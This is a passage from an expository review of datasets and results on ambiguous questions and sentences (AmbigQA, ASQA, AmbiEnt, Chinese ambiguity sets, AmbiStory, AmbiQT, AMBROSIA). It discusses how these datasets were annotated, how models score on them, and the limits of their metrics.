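Min and colleagues tested several systems on the new dataset. The best was SpanSeqGen, which retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages, ranks them by relevance, reads as many of the top ones as fit into its input, and writes a list of answers. Its strongest version combined several copies that had also trained on extra answers found by earlier copies.

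This version had an answers-only F1 of 42.3 on all the development questions and 31.7 on those with several answers, where its precision was 49.6% and its recall was 25.3%. On the more difficult test set, the corresponding F1 scores were 35.9 and 26.0.

These figures alone don't show whether SpanSeqGen answered only one reading or got the facts wrong. Judging by the number of answers per question, a system that always gave exactly one right answer would have a recall of at most about 39% on these questions. SpanSeqGen's recall was well below that, so it must often have found none of the answers.

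Min and colleagues inspected a sample of SpanSeqGen's outputs for 50 questions, 28 of which had several correctly recorded answers. SpanSeqGen found at least one answer to 21 of the 28, and all the answers to only one. In most of the partial successes, it stopped after a single answer. When asked who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*, for example, it named Brett Butler and left out three other actresses who had played characters of that name.

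The researchers suspect that SpanSeqGen's training made it stop too early. Its answer lists averaged 3.0 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the recorded lists averaged 6.7. If so, the short lists are weak evidence of whether the system could find the other readings, because the passages it had read may well have contained them.

Another system, Disambig-First, tried to recognize ambiguity from the question alone. It correctly judged whether a question was ambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common label. Its rewrites sounded sensible but often had nothing to do with the facts. For a question about where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed, one rewrite included the phrase "during Season 1 of the TV series", although it is a film. This failure fits what the workers experienced, since much of the ambiguity in AmbigQA is visible only to someone who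 has read about the subject.

SpanSeqGen did much better on unambiguous questions, giving the single right answer to 13 of the 20 in the sample. Its accuracy on all of NQ-Open was only about 42%. Min and colleagues suggest that NQ-Open scores had been too low because valid answers to ambiguous questions were marked wrong. This is plausible, but 20 questions are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

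### One paragraph for all the readings

A list of answers would not satisfy some people, so Stelmakh and colleagues ask for an explanatory paragraph in ASQA. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two answers because a revolution replaced the ruler that year, and someone who doesn't know about the revolution may find a list of two names confusing.

They started with the 7,207 AmbigQA questions that at least one annotator had found ambiguous. They removed 417 questions with more than six recorded readings, because that many would not fit into a coherent paragraph, which left 6,790. They trained 27 annotators because some had left out recorded readings in their first attempts. The annotators studied the instructions, discussed their mistakes in a video session and took a five-question exam.

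For each question, an annotator read the recorded rewrites and answers, along with relevant Wikipedia passages, and wrote a paragraph that connected them. Annotators had to support anything else they added with a Wikipedia passage. The researchers dropped 474 questions because annotators raised doubts about the recorded readings, which left 6,316 in the final dataset. Each training question has one paragraph, and each development or test question has two.

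ASQA adds explanations to AmbigQA's reference sets but no new readings. If the AmbigQA workers missed a reading, ASQA misses it too. ASQA can also contain the same reading twice. The question "Who was the mother of dragons married to?", about a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, has four rewrites, but their answers include only two husbands. Khal Drogo is the answer both to the rewrite about her first husband and to the one about a Dothraki leader. A system that leaves him out loses credit for two readings even though it has missed only one person.

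The best T5 system included 41.0% of the recorded short answers, compared with 51.8% for people who got only the question and searched for themselves. The gap was wider when human judges tried to answer the rewritten questions from each paragraph. They could answer 28.0% using T5's paragraphs and 52.7% using those written by the people who searched.

T5's main difficulty was finding the readings. When Stelmakh and colleagues gave it the recorded readings and the annotators' supporting passages, it included 88.7% of the short answers. With no passages, it included only 10.3%. It also made mistakes with passages that contained the answers. For example, its answer about the mother of dragons switched halfway to a potter from a different series of novels who makes dragons out of clay.

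The human score of 51.8% is perhaps the most useful number in ASQA. The annotators had no special training for this version of the task, and Stelmakh and colleagues treat their score as a conservative estimate of what people can do. Even so, the annotators were trying to write complete answers and left out about half of the recorded readings. They must have failed to find some that they would have included. Others may have been readings like the Leicester Square premiere, which a sensible writer could know about and still leave out. A system that scores 60% on ASQA may therefore cover more readings than a person would, and a score below 100% doesn't show that it has failed to understand the question.

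### What newer models score

More recent systems that search Wikipedia do only slightly better on AmbigQA than SpanSeqGen did. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, tested models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on all 2,002 development questions, including those with one answer. Parameter counts, a rough measure of model size, are in billions (B).

| System | Answers per question | F1 | Recall |
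|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no search | one | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch 32B, one run | one | 44.1 | 38.2 |
| ReSearch 32B, three runs combined | up to three | 47.8 | 44.1 |
| AbgSearch 7B | one or more | 47.5 | 43.9 |
| A²Search 7B | one or more | 48.1 | 43.2 |

The first model was only prompted to answer the question. ReSearch can search several times before it answers, but it was trained on questions with one recorded answer each and gives one answer per run. AbgSearch and A²Search were trained to list several answers when the evidence supports them. AbgSearch used AmbigQA's training questions, and A²Search used other questions with automatically collected answers.

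SpanSeqGen's F1 on the same development questions was 42.3, so the score seems to have risen by about six points in five years. The comparison is rough because the two groups of researchers may have treated questions with two accepted lists of answers differently. The newer systems were also fairly small, and only AbgSearch among them used AmbigQA's training questions, which SpanSeqGen was trained on.

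A system that gives one answer per question would reach a recall of only about 68% here even if every answer were right, because some questions have more than one answer. ReSearch's recall was 38.2%. Of the 62 points it was missing, about 32 were out of reach for any single-answer system, and the other 30 came from answers that were wrong or that Zhang and colleagues' exact string matching rejected. Combining three runs raised its recall by six points, so it could sometimes find a reading that it didn't report in a single run.

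On ASQA, a much larger model did better than people by one measure and slightly worse by another. *MARCH* (2025) tested Qwen3-235B without search, and its answers included 71.0% of the recorded short answers, compared with 51.8% for people who searched. Its Disambig-F1, which scores the answers that the RoBERTa model extracts from each paragraph, was 36.6, compared with 39.0 for people. Long answers could produce this pattern, since they have room for more correct names and dates but also give RoBERTa more text from which to extract a wrong answer. Qwen3-235B may also have seen some of the answers in training, because AmbigQA has been public since 2020.

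Checking for ambiguity before searching seems to help. *MARCH* also introduces CLARION, a system that first checks whether a question is ambiguous and rewrites it, then searches for each reading. With the same Qwen3 model, CLARION raised the average of the two ASQA scores from 53.8 to 71.6. People who could see the recorded readings averaged 87.9.

Coverage on AmbigQA is low partly because models lack the facts needed to answer. Su and Cardie gave their models each disambiguating rewrite as a separate question. GPT-4.1 answered 55.0% of the rewrites correctly, and got every rewrite right for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, the latter figure rose to 24.7%. A model that can't answer how many sacks each Clay Matthews had when asked about them separately has little chance of listing both figures when the question doesn't specify which player. GPT-4.1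 dates from 2025, and newer models can probably answer more of these questions.

Models still leave answers out when knowledge is less of a problem. On a set of questions derived from AmbigQA, *Factuality or Fiction?* (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 always gave at least one correct answer but often failed to give a second. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) reports that GPT-5's recall fell from 71% on unambiguous questions to 48% on ambiguous ones. Its questions are designed to require several steps of reasoning, so the scores aren't comparable with AmbigQA's.

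### Ambiguous questions about images

A question about a picture can be ambiguous because its words fit several things in the picture, such as "What colour is the car?" asked about a photo of a busy street. Ambiguous VQA, a dataset from 2023, contains image questions with several plausible answers. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, tested how well models could tell the dataset's ambiguous questions from the others. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 63, compared with about 72 on AmbigQA. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) introduced a dataset of questions whose wording fits several regions of an image. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Beyond the One*, define a question as ambiguous if at least two distinct regions of the image each support a valid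 answer. With this definition, annotators can identify ambiguity without first collecting every answer, which was the hardest part of building AmbigQA. Chen, Zou and colleagues also found that models report too few answers by default, even though the models' internal activity contains signs of the ambiguity. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, adjusted this activity when a question seemed ambiguous, so that models would list the possible objects or ask which one the user meant. The share of questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%. However, one region can support two readings. "How old is this bridge?" could be about the present structure or the first bridge on the site, and an annotator who only marks regions would count one reading.

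## Sentences whose readings were written out by linguists

AmbiEnt is a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the dataset for *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* and used this task to define ambiguity. A sentence counts as ambiguous if its readings lead to different labels when it is paired with a second sentence.

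One example in AmbiEnt pairs the premise "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with the hypothesis "The cat was not hit by a car." If the speaker is worried about a missing cat, the hypothesis could still be true, so the label is neutral. If the speaker is breaking bad news, a car did hit the cat, so the label is contradiction. AmbiEnt records both labels and a rewrite of the premise for each reading. The first rewrite replaces "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried", and the second replaces it with "I'm sorry to share that".

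The second sentence in each pair keeps the number of readings manageable, because readings that lead to the same label are grouped together. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses each, because words like "every" and "a" can combine in so many ways. Hardly any of those analyses would matter to a listener, and grouping by label removes most of them. It also means that a sentence can be ambiguous in one pair and not in another. "A car may have hit the cat" follows from both readings of the premise, so pairing it with that premise would give only one label.

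AmbiEnt also requires less factual knowledge than AmbigQA. Understanding the sentence about the cat doesn't require looking up facts such as a film's cast, so missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation for a low score.

### Building AmbiEnt

Liu and colleagues wrote 142 of the examples themselves or took them from textbooks and existing datasets. To get more, they started from pairs that two annotators of an older inference dataset had disagreed on. They gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, small groups of similar pairs and asked it to write new pairs related in the same way. They then kept only the pairs for which a classifier gave at least two labels a probability of 5% or more.

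Two of 37 linguistics students independently annotated each new pair. They chose all the labels that seemed valid and, if there was more than one, provided a rewrite for each. One of the paper's authors then merged the two annotations and could add readings that both students had missed. Students and authors could also discard bad examples, and 1,503 of the 2,616 pairs remained. With the 142 curated examples, AmbiEnt has 1,645 examples, of which 35.2% are ambiguous.

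That percentage doesn't show how common ambiguity is in ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous pairs. Surprisingly, nearly two thirds of the examples still had only one label.

The experts didn't always agree either. Four authors labeled the same 50 examples, and their Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. If AmbiEnt's reference sets contain errors, the most common is probably a missing or extra "neutral".

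The authors also sorted a sample of 100 ambiguous examples by type:

| Type | Share | Ambiguous wording | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 44.8% | "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" | The speaker is worried, or is breaking bad news |
| Lexical | 20.0% | "John and Anna are married" | To each other, or to other people |
| Syntactic | 8.6% | "more interesting seminars" | A larger number of interesting seminars, or seminars that are more interesting |
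| Scopal | 7.6% | "The novel has not been banned in many schools" | Many schools allow it, or few schools ban it |
| Coreference | 2.9% | "next December", said in March | This year's December, or next year's |
| Figurative | 1.9% | "It is difficult to believe" | It is shocking, or it is doubtful |
| Other | 14.3% | "half of all Americans" | Exactly half, or about half |

### Nine workers per example

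When annotators disagree about a label, researchers often treat the disagreement as noise and keep the majority's choice. To test whether ambiguity was a better explanation, Liu and colleagues showed ambiguous examples from AmbiEnt to workers on Mechanical Turk, with nine workers per example.

Each worker first chose a single label for the original pair. The worker then saw only the ambiguous sentence and three candidate readings, and marked whether each reading was possible. Two candidates were the linguists' rewrites. The third was a distractor, which the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Finally, the worker labeled the pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence.

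Workers agreed little on the labels for the original pairs, with a kappa of only 0.12. For the sentence about the cat, seven workers chose neutral and two chose contradiction. Kappa rose to 0.67 on the rewritten pairs, and all nine workers agreed on the label for each of the cat rewrites. On average, 93.7% of workers accepted all the true readings of a sentence.

These results are hard to explain as noise. Careless or confused workers would have kept disagreeing after the rewrite, but most of the disagreement disappeared when a few words changed. Nearly all the workers also accepted the reading they hadn't chosen, so they didn't have fixed and incompatible views of what the sentence meant. A majority vote on the cat example would have recorded only "neutral", and a model that answered "contradiction" would have been marked wrong for a reading that almost everyone accepts.

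Some workers may have noticed both readings from the start. In the example about next December, the wedding is either this year or next year, so the hypothesis that it is next year is false on the first reading and true on the second. Yet two of the nine workers chose neutral, which fits neither reading, perhaps because they saw that the date was unclear and had no other way to record it.

The experiment included only examples that experts had already judged ambiguous, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement in ordinary inference datasets comes from ambiguity. Workers also accepted the distractors 46.7% of the time. A sentence translated into Yorùbá and back is often still a fair paraphrase, so accepting a distractor was not always a mistake. This makes it difficult to know how many wrong readings the workers would have accepted.

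The workers only judged readings they were given, so the 93.7% also doesn't measure how well people find readings themselves. AmbigQA's workers, too, agreed much more about answers they were checking than about answers they had to find.

### Three tests of language models

Liu and colleagues then tested six models on the ambiguous examples. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-4, so the results show what models could do in early 2023.

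In the first test, the models had to write the readings. The prompt stated that an ambiguity made a claim hard to judge, gave four solved examples, and asked for two or three readings that led to different judgments. The models therefore didn't have to notice the ambiguity themselves. Three workers judged each of 50 outputs per model. An output was correct only if a majority accepted every reading in it and agreed with the model's label for each one.

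GPT-4 was correct on 32% of the examples, ChatGPT on 18%, Meta's LLaMA on 10% and the other three on 4% or less. By a similar standard, the linguists' own rewrites were correct 89.7% of the time. Because there were only 50 examples, GPT-4's true rate could be from about 21% to 46%, still far below the linguists' rate.

This score doesn't measure how many of the recorded readings a model recovers, because one bad rewrite makes the whole output wrong, while a model that lists two of three recorded readings can still pass. Liu and colleagues also computed EDIT-F1 against the linguists' rewrites. GPT-4 scored 18.0. InstructGPT scored 14.5 and ChatGPT 13.0, even though the workers accepted only 4% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 18% of ChatGPT's. EDIT-F1 therefore seems a poor way to rank models on this task.

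Some of the correct outputs came from a shortcut. The sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" can mean that his mother advises him to follow his dreams, or that he ignores her advice in order to follow them. The hypothesis paired with this sentence is that he follows his dreams. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one reading and "and therefore does not follow his dreams" for the other.

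Each addition forces one reading, so the workers could reasonably accept it. But a model can produce both additions from the hypothesis alone, without identifying what is ambiguous about the sentence. The 32% may therefore overstate how often GPT-4 could have explained the ambiguity to a user.

In the second test, the models had to recognize a reading of an ambiguous sentence by judging four statements true or false: the sentence may mean this, doesn't necessarily mean this, cannot mean this, and can only mean this. The first two are always true and the last two always false. GPT-4 judged 63.0% of the statements correctly, and the other models between about 50% and 58%. Guessing would get 50%. GPT-4 judged all four statements correctly for 2.5% of the readings, less than the 6.25% expected from guessing.

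GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second. A program that answered "True" to everything would contradict itself in the same way, while one that ignored the sentence and looked only at the wording of the statement could get a perfect score. The test may therefore measure how GPT-4 handled words like "only" more than whether it could recognize the readings.

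In the third test, Liu and colleagues looked at how probable a model rates different continuations of an ambiguous sentence, without asking it any questions. If the speaker is worried about the cat, the next sentence might be "I haven't seen her since last night." If the speaker is breaking bad news, it might be "The vet did everything she could." A model that takes both readings into account should give neither continuation a very low probability.

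To measure this, the researchers had the model write 100 continuations $c$ for each rewrite $d_i$. They then compared how likely the model considered each continuation after the rewrite and after the ambiguous sentence $a$. The average difference estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D\big(P(\cdot \mid d_i)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid a)\big) \approx \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \log \frac{P(c_j \mid d_i)}{P(c_j \mid a)}$$

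A model passed an example if this number was smaller for every true reading than for a distractor, a copy of the ambiguous sentence with one noun replaced.

The comparison with a distractor is useful because even an ideal model would not have a divergence of zero. Suppose the model treats the ambiguous sentence as a mixture of its readings and gives reading $i$ the weight $w_i$. Then $P(c \mid a)$ is at least $w_i P(c \mid d_i)$, so the divergence is at most $-\log w_i$. With natural logarithms, this limit is 0.69 for a reading with a weight of 50% and 3.0 for one with a weight of 5%. A model can therefore have a large divergence for an unusual reading without having missed that reading.

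FLAN-T5, a Google model, passed on 81.0% of the examples, GPT-3 on 75.7%, InstructGPT on 71.4% and LLaMA on 68.9%, where chance was 32.8%. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't give access to the probabilities. FLAN-T5 hadn't written a single correct set of readings in the first test, and its score here is only weak evidence that it could represent the readings it had failed to report. The distractor might replace "school" with "library", so a model could pass just by detecting that a continuation was about the wrong building.

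### Predicting the set of labels

A model could also predict which labels are valid without the rewrites. AmbiEnt is too small to train on, so Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on existing inference data and tested them on ambiguous and unambiguous examples. At least one of the three labels must be valid, which leaves seven possible sets. The best classifier predicted the exact set 43.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

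This score is low. Since 64.8% of the examples have only one label, a system that always labeled those examples correctly but never predicted ambiguity would have scored 64.8%.

The researchers also used a classifier of this kind to look for misleading political claims. They generated five paraphrases of each of 200 claims and flagged a claim if any paraphrase received more than one label. This method found 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but only 12.4% of the flagged claims were among them. Some of the other flags were reasonable. One claim said that Rhode Island was "almost dead last" in how long murderers must stay in prison before parole, which could mean the shortest time or the longest. The fact-checkers hadn't mentioned this ambiguity. The true precision is therefore probably higher than 12.4%, though it is unclear by how much.

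### Newer models on AmbiEnt

Nobody seems to have run the first test, in which models write the readings, on a model from 2025 or 2026. The newer results are about detection, which only requires a model to tell ambiguous examples from unambiguous ones.

In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, on 62 ambiguous examples and their unambiguous counterparts. When prompted to answer "Ambiguous" if they found the question ambiguous, neither model did so on any of the ambiguous examples. When prompted to stop and consider whether they had enough context, GPT-4o flagged 21% of the ambiguous examples and Llama flagged 1.6%. The models answered between 68% and 74% of the unambiguous examples correctly, depending on the model and the prompt.

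GPT-4o flagged ambiguity far more often when it came from a pronoun, as in "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon." With the first prompt, it flagged 83% of such sentences, but it got only 42% of the unambiguous ones right because it flagged many of those too. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, also flagged too many, getting 73% of the ambiguous sentences and 42% of the unambiguous ones right. People got about 78% and 77%. Since GPT-4o can use the answer "Ambiguous", its 0% on AmbiEnt needs another explanation. It may have used "neutral" for unclear cases, as some of the human workers may have done.

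Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) tested newer models in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*. They compared methods of calculating an ambiguity score from a model's outputs, rating each method on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On AmbiEnt, seven established methods scored between 51 and 59 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The paper's own method, ShaQ, scored 77.7 with that model and 76.5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

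ShaQ uses a language model to find the phrases that might be ambiguous and to write possible clarifications of each one. The model then answers the question under every combination of clarifications. If $Y$ is the answer, $x$ the input and $C$ the clarification, the uncertainty in the answer, measured as entropy $H$, splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{due to ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\,[H(Y \mid x, c)]}_{\text{left after clarification}}$$

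Suppose a model always answers "neutral" when the speaker is worried about the cat and "contradiction" when the speaker is breaking bad news. If the two clarifications are equally likely, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it due to ambiguity. If the model's answers still varied after each clarification, the remaining uncertainty would have some other cause, such as missing knowledge.

This may explain why some of the older methods do so badly. Several give the model the same input repeatedly and check whether its answers vary. A model that defaults to "neutral" gives the same answer every time, so these methods miss the ambiguity. ShaQ can still detect it because the clarifications make the model answer under each reading. The high score therefore suggests that GPT-5.4 mini can often find and use a second reading when something prompts it to.

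*Trick or Neat* (2025) found that simple classifiers could identify ambiguous sentences from the models' internal activity, although the models made little use of this information in their answers. The researchers suggest, however, that the models may partly rely on memorization instead of understanding the ambiguity.

### Ambiguous sentences in Chinese

AmbiEnt is entirely in English. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences with short contexts, and native speakers wrote out the readings. The sentences fall into three main categories:

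- **Lexical:** Xiao Ming admires a *dùjuān* on a branch, which can be a cuckoo or an azalea.
- **Syntactic:** A manager says "we need *zǔzhī rényuán*", which can mean that they need to organize the staff or that they need staff who organize things.
- **Semantic-pragmatic:** A nurse asks a patient "Can you close the window?", which can be a request or a question about the patient's abilities.

Some of these readings are unlikely. Most patients would take the nurse's question as a request and close the window, so a model that left out the literal reading would hardly have misunderstood the nurse.

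The researchers asked eight models to explain the possible meanings of each sentence, then used a language model to count how many of the recorded meanings each answer included. Recall, the share of recorded meanings found, ranged from 26.7% for the smallest model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, to 39.7% for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. No model produced exactly the recorded set of meanings for any sentence. Telling the models that the sentence was ambiguous changed recall by at most about two percentage points, perhaps because the researchers had already asked for possible meanings in the original prompt.

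The exact-match scores of zero look suspicious. All the published recall and F1 scores on this test fit 136 test sentences if the scorer checked for four meanings per sentence, ignored any extra ones and almost never found more than two. But each of the nine examples that Wu and colleagues print in their overview has two readings. Perhaps the scorer counted every reading twice, once as an explanation and once as a rewritten sentence. If so, a model that found both readings would get a recall of only 50% and could never match the set exactly, and DeepSeek-R1's real recall would be about 79%. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but it makes the zeros weak evidence that models can't find the readings.

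The detection results don't have this problem. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 62.6, averaged over the two possible answers, when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. A much smaller classifier trained for the task reached 91.8. DeepSeek-R1 reached 87.0 when the researchers added similar solved examples to the prompt, so much of the gap may have arisen because the original prompt didn't make clear what the annotators counted as ambiguous.

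Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, found direct evidence that a model can identify a reading and then drop it. They asked Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, whether a Chinese phrase about damaged machinery was ambiguous. The model correctly listed two readings, "all the damaged machinery" and "the completely damaged machinery", but then rated the first as more natural and answered that the phrase was not ambiguous. Anyone scoring only the final answer would have concluded that the model had missed the second reading.

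Mo and colleagues also had models translate ambiguous sentences into English 50 times each, since a translator often has to choose a reading. One phrase can mean "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". The base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which was trained only to predict text, chose the first reading in 42% of its translations and the second in 40%. The version trained to follow instructions chose the second every time. The base version of the 14-billion-parameter model chose the first reading in 86% of its translations and the second in 4%, and the instruction-trained version chose the first every time.

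So instruction training can turn a preference for one reading, or even a near tie, into the same reading every time, and that reading can differ between models of different sizes. For some of the other sentences, though, the base models already gave only one reading.

### Rating how plausible each reading is

The datasets so far treat a reading as either valid or not. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) instead records people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible each meaning of an ambiguous word is. It contains 1,899 short stories and 19,049 ratings, with at least five ratings for each combination of a story and a meaning.

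For each story, crowdworkers wrote a sentence with an ambiguous word, and GPT-4o wrote three sentences to introduce it. In one story, Alice and Jeremy are running out of home-grown fruit, "so they went out for a date." Other workers then wrote two endings, each meant to favor one meaning. In one, the couple go to a restaurant, and in the other, they find no dates to pick and have to visit a supermarket. A third version of each story has no ending.

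The ratings record differences that a list of valid readings would lose. In a story without an ending, where the hotel blankets were "pretty lousy", every annotator gave "very bad" a 5, while "infested with lice" got a 2 or a 3. A dataset that listed valid readings would have to include the lice reading or leave it out, and neither choice seems quite right. A model that mentioned only the poor quality of the blankets would have 50% recall if the list included the lice reading and 100% if it didn't.

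People didn't agree very closely on the ratings (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.506). About half the ratings were a 1 or a 5, and only 15% were a 3, so people usually preferred one meaning even in stories designed to be ambiguous. Adding an ending changed a meaning's mean rating by an average of 0.80 points, and some endings hardly changed it.

Gehring and Roth compared models' ratings with the human average. They counted a rating as accurate if it was within one standard deviation of the average, or within one point if the standard deviation was less than one. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate, at 81.6% when the prompt included examples. Always answering 4 would have scored 55.8%, and the annotators who agreed best with their groups averaged 89.2%. A small Llama model's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 79.5% after training on other AmbiStory words.

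Some errors came from misleading words. In one story, a performer with a large audience waits for his "cue", and the ending mentions snooker. People rated the billiards-stick meaning 2.8 on average, but GPT-4o rated it 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rated it 5. Other errors are more debatable. When a backpacker "ended up in a strange state", people rated the meaning "an administrative district of a nation" 4.4 on average, while DeepSeek-V3 rated it 2. Gehring and Roth point out that the state could also be a country, which has a separate dictionary definition, so the low rating may reflect a finer distinction than people usually make.

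AmbiStory gives the model each meaning and requires only a rating, so a good score doesn't show that the model would have produced that meaning on its own.

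## Questions built to be ambiguous

AmbigQA's workers could miss a reading, and AmbiEnt's experts sometimes disagreed on the labels. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deliberately writing ambiguous questions. If they build a database in which a question has exactly two sensible answers, they already know both readings.

Much of this work uses database questions. The model being tested gets a question in English and the database's schema (the names of its tables and columns), and has to write an SQL query that answers the question. The query names the columns to show, the tables they come from and the conditions a row must meet, and a computer can run it to get the matching rows.

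### One request, two queries

In the AMBROSIA request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget can apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The simplified query for the first reading is:

```sql
SELECT title FROM films
WHERE (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20;
```

The query for the second reading moves the brackets:

```sql
SELECT title FROM films
WHERE genre = 'Horror' OR (genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20);
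```

Suppose the database contains these four made-up films:

| Title | Genre | Budget (millions) | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Night Ward* | Horror | 20 | yes | yes |
| *The Cellar* | Horror | 5 | no | yes |
| *Cold Trail* | Thriller | 20 | yes | yes |
| *Last Call* | Thriller | 60 | no | no |

Only *The Cellar* separates the two readings, so whoever builds the database has to include a horror film with a different budget.

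A model can also reach the second reading by accident. Saparina and Lapata (2025) print one model's list of five interpretations of this request. None of them clearly describes horror films as having any budget. But two of the model's queries have no brackets, so SQL applies the budget condition only to thrillers. A scorer that checks only the query results could credit the model with a reading it did not clearly describe.

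### Editing the database and keeping the question

*Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiQT, an early dataset of this kind. They made it from Spider, a standard collection of database questions with one recorded query each. They edited the schemas and kept the questions unchanged, which gave them more control. AmbiQT has just over 3,000 questions with two valid queries each.

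| What the edit adds | Questions | Example | The two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second column name | 1,240 | List the ids of all students | Use one of two columns that could hold the id |
| A second table name | 1,417 | How many singers do we have? | Count the rows of one of two tables |
| A second table holding one of the columns | 288 | What are the makers and models? | Read both columns from one table, or fetch the maker from the other |
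| A table of stored averages and totals | 101 | The average weight of each type of pet | Calculate the averages, or read the stored ones |

For the first two edits, ChatGPT suggested two synonyms for a name, and the researchers replaced the original with both. Spider's questions often repeat the original name word for word, so keeping it would have made one of the two queries the obvious choice.

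Bhaskar and colleagues then checked whether each system's five top-ranked queries included at least one of the two recorded queries, and whether they included both. T5-3B, a version of Google's T5 trained on Spider, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produced their five by beam search. This method builds several queries at once, one token at a time, and keeps the most probable partial queries at each step. The researchers asked ChatGPT for its five best choices.

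In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of questions with at least one recorded query in the top five, and the second is the percentage with both.

| | Column names | Table names | Second table | Stored averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52.7 / 22.7 | 55.7 / 37.3 | 77.8 / 15.6 | 57.4 / 8.9 |
| Codex | 55.6 / 10.4 | 59.8 / 14.3 | 83.7 / 43.8 | 77.2 / 24.7 |
| T5-3B | 59.0 / 11.7 | 57.9 / 21.9 | 86.8 / 27.8 | 58.4 / 15.8 |
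| LogicalBeam | 66.6 / 28.0 | 67.3 / 42.6 | 87.2 / 59.4 | 64.4 / 24.8 |

The systems had five attempts to produce two queries and still usually missed at least one. Bhaskar and colleagues read the outputs and found that most were small variations on the top choice. One question asks for the names of high school students and how many friends each has, in a database with a `full_name` column and a `given_name` column. None of T5-3B's five queries used `full_name`. The first used `given_name`, the second and third kept that column but grouped or joined the rows differently, and the fourth and fifth got the column name wrong, using `name` and `giving_name`.

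Keeping more candidates at each step of beam search generally lowered the share of questions with both queries, because the search found even more variations of the model's most probable query. Tripling the number of outputs helped only slightly, except with table names. Random sampling did worse than beam search because the models concentrated so much probability on a few outputs that the samples were often identical.

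LogicalBeam, the researchers' own method, makes the outputs differ in ways that matter. It first writes a template of the query without any names, then writes alternatives with one more or one fewer joined table or selected column. When it fills in the templates, it considers alternatives only for the names of tables and columns. LogicalBeam uses Flan-T5, another 3-billion-parameter Google model. It found both queries for 28.0% of the column questions, compared with 8.7% for Flan-T5 with ordinary beam search. The two versions had different training, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the model could often write the second query and that ordinary beam search had missed it.

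It is less clear how much a user would lose if a system missed one of AmbiQT's readings. Saparina and Lapata object that copying and renaming a table duplicates its contents and makes the database unrealistic. A sensible designer would not list the same people in both a "Screenwriters" table and a "Scriptwriters" table. Where two tables do hold the same data, both queries return the same answer, and the ambiguity is only about which table to use.

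### Building a database around the ambiguity

Saparina and Lapata wanted AMBROSIA's questions to stay ambiguous in a realistic database, which is difficult because the data often rule out all but one reading. If the gyms in a database had no activity in common, for example, nobody would take "What activities does each gym offer?" to mean the shared activities. They therefore generated databases that keep the questions ambiguous. AMBROSIA has 846 databases, in 16 domains such as banking and filmmaking, and 1,277 ambiguous questions of three types.

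| Type | Questions | Example | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 501 | What activities does each gym offer? | A list for each gym, or the activities that all gyms share |
| Attachment | 362 | Show the writers and editors on work for hire | Both groups on such contracts, or all writers but only those editors |
| Vagueness | 414 | Who issued CD Special? | The bank, the branch, or both |

The request for horror films and thrillers is an attachment question, because it is unclear which words "with a 20M budget" attaches to.

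The vague questions fit the usual idea of ambiguity less well. A bank and its branch can both have issued the same savings product, so the question isn't ambiguous by Lee and colleagues' test. The third reading combines the other two and contains their answers, so a model that returned only that query would give the user all the answers but get a recall of one third.

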